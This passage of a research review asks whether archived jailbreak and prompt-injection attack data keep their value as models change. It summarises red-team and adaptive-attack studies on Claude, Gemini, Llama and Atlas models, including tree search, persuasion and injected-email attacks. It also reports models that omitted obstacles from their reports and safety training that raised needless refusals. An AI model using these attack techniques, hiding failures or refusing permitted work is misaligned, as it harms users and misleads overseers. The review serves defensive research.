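Chance also affects these figures. Dziemian and colleagues replayed each attack only once on each model, and some attacks failed even on the model they had originally succeeded against. A single trial can be misleading. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), models responded to each jailbreak prompt ten times, and nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harmfulness score.

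A large archive may also contain fewer ideas than its size suggests. One participant in the competition contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, telling the agent each time that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Versions of this template worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. The template is worth training against, but a model would probably learn much less from these 63 records than from 63 different attacks.

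The competition's organisers shared attacks with the companies whose models those attacks had beaten. The companies can now train on the attacks, so if the same attacks work less often on future models, targeted training will be one possible reason.

### Repeating the training with a different random seed

A new version can lose some weaknesses and gain others even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* isolates this effect with 25 collections of pretraining data, the general text a model learns from before safety training. Each collection was used to train three base models that differed only in their random seed. Two copies of each base model then went through the same safety training with the examples in different orders, which gave 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. Every model responded 20 times to each of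 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

The table shows how often attacks that worked on one model also worked on another. A jailbreak counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| Difference between the two models | Reliable jailbreaks that stayed reliable | Pairs in which the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 75.0% | 67% |
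| New pretraining run on the same data | 60.9% | 27% |

A new pretraining run thus changed which attacks worked, even though the attacks, the pretraining data and the safety-training examples stayed the same. Changing the pretraining data too reduced the share of jailbreaks that stayed reliable only slightly further, to 58.7%.

Individual attacks became stronger or weaker, but the overall success rate changed much less. On the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. If a large set of stored attacks often works on one release but hardly works on the next, a new training run is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

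This inference is weaker for the latest models. These small models failed to refuse about 28% of the time, after correction for the judge's mistakes. A model that fails far less often may have weaknesses that depend more on the details of its particular training run.

### New attacks on three Claude models

In the red-team study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco looked for current weaknesses instead of replaying attacks that had worked before.

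Franco ran two kinds of attack against all three models. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the ones that come closest to succeeding and develops them. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any response from the target. Franco also tried fixed disguises on two of the models, including ciphers, text encodings and well-known role-play prompts. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

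| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each model. Developers have known about them for years, so training against them is a plausible explanation, but Franco did not test the disguises on older models for comparison.

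The models' worst categories barely overlapped. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of those involving software exploits, while the success rates for both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

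For stored data, the most relevant comparison is between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. In Franco's counts for tree search and persuasion, child-safety requests made up 18% of the successful attacks on Fable 5 and 6% of those on Fable 5.1, while the share from criminal and economic requests rose from 8% to 21%. Persuasion accounted for 33 of the 426 successes against Fable 5 (8%) and 597 of the 1,282 against Fable 5.1 (47%). An archive of successful attacks on Fable 5 would therefore have contained few examples of persuasion, which worked often on Fable 5.1.

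However, the attacking model also changed, as did the model that scored prompts during tree search. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B that no longer refused requests, and Fable 5.1 with a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the new failures may therefore come from a better attacker, which might have produced some of them in Fable 5 too.

Franco gives several reasons to think that the attacker does not fully explain the changes in success rates. The two attacking models are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should also raise success rates fairly evenly, but persuasion became far more effective and tree search only somewhat more. On child-safety requests, tree search succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

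The argument from evenness is not very strong. Tree search can use the target's responses to correct a poor first draft, but persuasion depends entirely on the first draft, so a better attacker might improve persuasion more than tree search. Franco thinks the direction of the change is better supported than its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so.

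The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids this problem because both faced the same attacker. However, Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, and an empty response can't count as harmful. When Franco counted only attempts that received a response, tree search worked almost equally often on the two models (10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5), but persuasion still worked much less often on Fable 5. An attack can therefore disappear from one version's failures because the model gives no response, and might work again on a successor that responds more often.

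Comparing only two versions can also hide a temporary setback. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measures how often models write code that works but is insecure. In three model families, this rate rose in the middle version and fell in the newest, so comparing the first and last would have shown only the improvement.

Franco did not know what data Anthropic used to train the three models. The study shows where the models were weak, but not whether old attack data had made them stronger or whether new data would have done better.

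### When only the attacks change

New attacks can succeed far more often than old ones against the same system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose a method likely to work and revised the attacks according to the defence's responses. Their methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

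Three of these defences rely on training a model on examples of attacks. Against one of them, Meta SecAlign, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time. A search program that adapted its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also beat the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, in every case tested. Against StruQ, a successful attack could imitate instructions from the system's operator.

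Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier ones in image classification. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that only training that keeps generating attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness. This agrees with the theory of adversarial training, but their results do not measure how much of the problem comes from the age of the attacks, because the adaptive attackers also had far more computing power than the original tests allowed and could exploit each defence's design.

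Results for one of the defences also suggest that fresh attacks are not enough. Developers trained the Data Sentinel detector to resist adaptive attacks, using an objective that sets an attacker against a defender, but it still failed every time. The range of attacks in training may therefore matter as much as how recent they are.

Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for a new automated attacker is better evidence of safety than a low rate on stored prompts, but it does not show that a model is safe.

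### Keeping an attack detector up to date

A developer can update a separate attack detector much more often than the language model it protects. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses such a detector to measure how quickly attack data become outdated. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The detector, a small language model trained on the first month of labelled data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

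Weekly retraining largely prevented this decline. Each week, the existing detector labelled the new prompts, and a new detector was trained on those labels and all the earlier data. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the updated detectors caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector without updates. Human labels for the new prompts worked no better than the detector's own.

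The original data kept most of their value. In the final month, the detector trained only on the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the same setting. Keeping a broad range of examples also seems to matter. At a setting with 1% false alarms, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when it was retrained on all the data, 97.8% when it was retrained only on the half it was least certain about, and 98.0% when it was never retrained. The paper suggests that using all the data prevents the detector's labelling mistakes from accumulating.

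Self-labelling works only if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the existing detector to recognise them. Such resemblance is more likely in this dataset because about 3,000 of its jailbreaks combine 76 templates with different harmful questions.

The continually updated detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. A different detector, which checks what a prompt does instead of how it looks, caught 59% and 40%. If a prompt leads to a harmful response, this detector puts ten other harmful questions into the same template and checks whether a model answers those too. It could help a developer find new kinds of attack to add to the training data.

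The speed of the decline may differ today. The data come from 2023 and cover reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by people. Franco found that fixed disguises, including role-play, almost never work on two recent Claude models. The experiment also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program feedback from four detectors, and the program got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

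An old jailbreak that no longer works on the protected model is still a correct example of a jailbreak. A detector can therefore keep learning from it even when the protected model, which is trained to refuse, no longer can.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the protected model stays fixed and only the prompts change. But developers were updating their models during the same months, and users had a reason to abandon jailbreaks that no longer worked. The attackers' prompts therefore probably changed partly in response to safety training on earlier prompts.

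## What developers report about reusing data between versions

Developers know which records they trained each version on and where those records came from, so they could answer questions that outside testers can't. Most of their reports describe only what they chose to do, with no comparison to a model trained on the opposite choice. Meta's papers on its Llama models describe in unusual detail what it kept and replaced from one round to the next.

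### Fresh comparisons and old responses in Llama 2

Meta made five successive RLHF versions of the Llama 2 chat model, V1 to V5. Workers wrote prompts and compared pairs of responses, which Meta collected in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it learned from. Each new chat model's responses are somewhat different, so Meta collected comparisons of its latest models' responses before each new round.

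The paper does not measure this loss of accuracy. Its closest evidence is a test of several reward models on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's older ones. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with the human labels on 68.4% of Anthropic's comparisons but only 53.4% of Meta's, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's own safety reward model, which had trained on both kinds of data, scored 74.7% on Anthropic's comparisons and 64.5% on Meta's. It dropped about 10 points despite having trained on Meta's data, probably because Meta's pairs were harder to judge. The Open Assistant model dropped five points more, which could be due to unfamiliar responses, Meta's labelling rules, or differences between the two reward models.

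Meta also used the reward model to choose responses for supervised training, a method called rejection sampling. The latest chat model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on the highest-scoring one. Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the previous one. It then noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poetry. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds, and it reports that this solved the problem.

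Discarding old data apparently did some harm to the model, but Meta found the problem by reading outputs and gives no figures for how much restoring the data helped. Later versions also used reward models trained on more comparisons, which may explain some of the improvement. The old data that helped were good answers for the model to copy, so the episode is only weak evidence about the value of old failures.

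Meta also reused adversarial prompts that workers had written to collect safety comparisons. During RLHF, the current model generated new responses to them. Meta's reward models scored a checkpoint trained with these prompts higher for safety than one trained without them, and about the same for helpfulness. This shows that reusing the prompts was better than leaving them out, but not how they would compare with new ones.

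For some adversarial prompts, Meta generated new answers by adding an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. This helped most where the original answer was poor. Where it was already good, the new answer was sometimes vaguer and full of generic warnings, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. A developer refreshing an old archive could use the same check, since the current model may already handle many of the prompts well.

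Keeping more safety data also led to more needless refusals. Meta trained six models on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness stayed the same. Needless refusals remained very rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous.

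### Retesting old attacks on Llama 2

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2. Meta tested each new release candidate on the prompts that had produced violations in earlier exercises. On average, a new candidate resisted 90% of them.

That figure probably makes the candidates look safer than they were. Meta also trained on data from the red-teaming exercises, so a candidate may have resisted some prompts because it had already learned the right response to them. *Llama 2* does not report how many of the prompts would have failed if they had been tried again on the model they first worked against.

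### Old and recent preference data in Llama 3

A year later, Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, except pairs whose responses were similar in quality, but used the newest batches for DPO. One passage states that Meta used only these batches for DPO and another that it "primarily" used them, so a few older pairs may have remained.

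Meta favored recent pairs for DPO because they are closer to what the model in training would write. These pairs were still slightly stale, because the best models from earlier rounds had written the responses. Using different data for the reward model and DPO fits the experiments on preference data. Wolf and colleagues' reward models did best with every round of comparisons, while DPO worked better on recent responses. But Meta does not report a DPO run on the full collection. It also made the prompts more complex as the model improved, so the newest batches differed from the old ones in difficulty as well as age.

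Meta kept using stored prompts for supervised training. For each prompt, it usually generated 10 to 30 new responses with the latest chat model and used the reward model to pick the best.

After writing a guideline on the tone of refusals, Meta revised its existing safety answers to match, using both a language model and human editors. Meta reports that the model's wording improved significantly, but not whether the revision affected the model's resistance to attacks. Meta also included adversarial examples in DPO but doesn't give their age, so it is unclear whether the preference for recent batches applied to them.

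Meta's red team found that several kinds of attack worked on one Llama 3 checkpoint after another, especially in combination. They included hypothetical scenarios, role-play and conversations that gradually became more harmful. The people who attacked Llama 2 had already used hypothetical questions and long conversations. Records from 2023 therefore still contained relevant kinds of attack in 2024, although Meta gives no success rates and the exact prompts may have stopped working.

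### Public red-team data from other models

A developer can also train on attacks against another company's models. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on its own safety comparisons and on all 43,966 comparisons in Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset. That number matches the roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project, all of which came from models without RLHF.

Meta started with public datasets while it collected its own comparisons. It kept the public datasets because it saw no sign that they made the reward models worse, and thought they might help keep the chat model from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. However, *Llama 2* gives no results for a safety reward model trained without Anthropic's public data, so it is unclear whether or how much that data helped.

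The *ReSI* experiments are better evidence that public prompts can still be useful, since Safin-1 became more resistant to X-Teaming after one round of training with WildJailbreak prompts. But Zheng and colleagues did not train another copy on the same number of newly written prompts, so the result does not show how useful the public prompts are for training compared with new ones.

### Stored and adaptive attacks on Gemini

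Google DeepMind has published some of the most useful figures on replaying old attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions hidden in retrieved data, such as an email, could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The residual success rate, meaning the share of prompts successful against 2.0 that still worked on 2.5, was therefore between 11% and 20%, depending on how many of the prompts that worked on 2.5 had failed on 2.0.

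They then ran three attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens. The table gives success rates for stealing a passport number through two of the agent's functions:

| Attack program | Function | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
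| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than in the replay. Shi and colleagues conclude that using the old attacks alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness. However, the gap between 18% and 42% can't be attributed to staleness alone, because the replay covered five functions and three kinds of private information, while the new attacks covered only two functions and one kind. The new figures also seem to be for the best attack each program found, while the replay figures are averages over a large set.

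Shi and colleagues made the training data by writing varied conversations and inserting thousands of successful attacks. To get the correct responses, they added a warning about private information to a model's prompt and kept only the answers that followed the user's request. This kept the responses close to what the model would already write, which reduced the risk that training would make it worse at other tasks.

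Shi and colleagues don't state which version the training attacks were made for. They attacked only Gemini 2.0 in their earlier experiments, so they probably made these attacks for it too. If so, stale attacks with newly written responses contributed to Gemini 2.5's improvement, but that model also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

The training set included the email function but not the calendar function. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar, which suggests that the defence did not fully carry over. But the other two programs' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. The training data also included attacks from all three programs, so the test does not show how well Gemini 2.5 resists other methods.

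One result supports keeping old attacks for testing. Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 in turn and compared attacks made for the undefended model with attacks made for each defended one. The older attacks did better in eight of the 24 comparisons. They suspect that a defence can give an attack program poor feedback on its drafts without making the model much safer, and they recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

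A stored attack can become more dangerous with time. Google has run its attacks on successive Gemini versions since early 2024, and the models' general abilities improved far more than their robustness. Some versions became easier to attack because they followed instructions better, including the attacker's. An archive of only successful attacks would omit those that failed because the old model could not carry them out.

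### Continuous retraining of the Atlas agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for Atlas's browser agent, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. An automated attacker tries draft attacks on a simulation of the agent, sees the agent's private reasoning, and revises the attacks. In one example, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

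When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. One such round produced a checkpoint that OpenAI released to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also have its system imitate techniques seen in real attacks. An old attack would then provide a technique for making new examples, much as Dai and colleagues reran old attack methods on each new image classifier.

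Prioritizing current failures avoids spending much of the training on problems the agent has already learned to handle. It could also let an earlier fix wear off if nothing else in the training covers it. OpenAI does not mention keeping old attacks or retesting them, and gives no success rates from before and after the update.

### Data age and regressions in recent system cards

OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks. In its test on one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI does not say alongside these figures how old the jailbreaks are. If it had collected them by attacking GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would favour Astra in the same way that the replay favoured Gemini 2.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does separate static jailbreak tests from multi-turn ones.

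For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released to ChatGPT users in October 2026, OpenAI updated its safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence, using lessons from real use. In the news report *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Bao Yilong writes that Sol scored 0.980 for handling the most serious biological and chemical requests, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while cybersecurity scores were about the same. OpenAI could have added examples, replaced them or corrected their labels, and the scores don't show which of these helped. OpenAI also used attacks from GPT-Red in this training, as it had for GPT-5.6.

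A later version can still regress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions to the prompt. This fix doesn't require a new training set, but it works only where the developer controls the prompt.

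Anthropic's current products make stale data harder to define. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because filters on Fable 5 detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. For those requests, records of attacks on Opus 4.8 describe a model that is still answering users. Filters can also hide a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. If an old attack fails on Fable 5.1, the developer has to test the model without its safeguards to find out whether training stopped the attack.

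### The cost of refreshing old data

The published figures use different units, but they give some idea of the work involved:

| Task | Published example |
|---|---|
| Generate new responses to an old prompt | 10 to 30 responses, scored by a reward model (Llama 3) |
| Judge a response by current rules | Three human ratings per response (Llama 2's safety tests) |
| Make a new automated attack | Under $10 for an attack that worked in most test cases (Gemini 2.0 Flash, without defences) |
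| Find a new failure by hand | 33 minutes at first, later 2 hours 13 minutes (Llama 2 7B) |

The times in the last row come from the rate at which Meta's red team found prompts that produced violations. That rate fell from 1.8 prompts per person per hour to 0.45 over several rounds. Finding 1,000 such prompts would have taken about 560 person-hours at the first rate and 2,200 at the second, so fresh human data takes longer to collect as a model becomes safer.

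Replaying old prompts can be a quick way to find some current failures. If a developer has 1,000 prompts that worked on the previous version and 10% still work, as in Meta's retests, one replay finds about 100 failures. At Meta's later rate, finding 100 by hand would take about 220 hours. The replay requires generating 1,000 responses and judging each one, which would take 3,000 human ratings at the standard of Llama 2's safety tests. However, the 100 failures may be variations on a few familiar tricks, while searching by hand could find new ones.

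Two automated attacks, TAP and Actor Critic, were run on both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. TAP needed about 2,160 queries to find its best email attack on Gemini 2.5, down from 2,700 on Gemini 2.0, although the attack it found was much less successful. Actor Critic needed almost three times as many queries on Gemini 2.5 as on Gemini 2.0. At a few dollars per attack, a developer could afford to run automated attacks on every checkpoint and save human attackers for the kinds of weakness that the programs miss. The $10 figure covers only the attacker's costs, not the work of building the test scenarios and checking the results.
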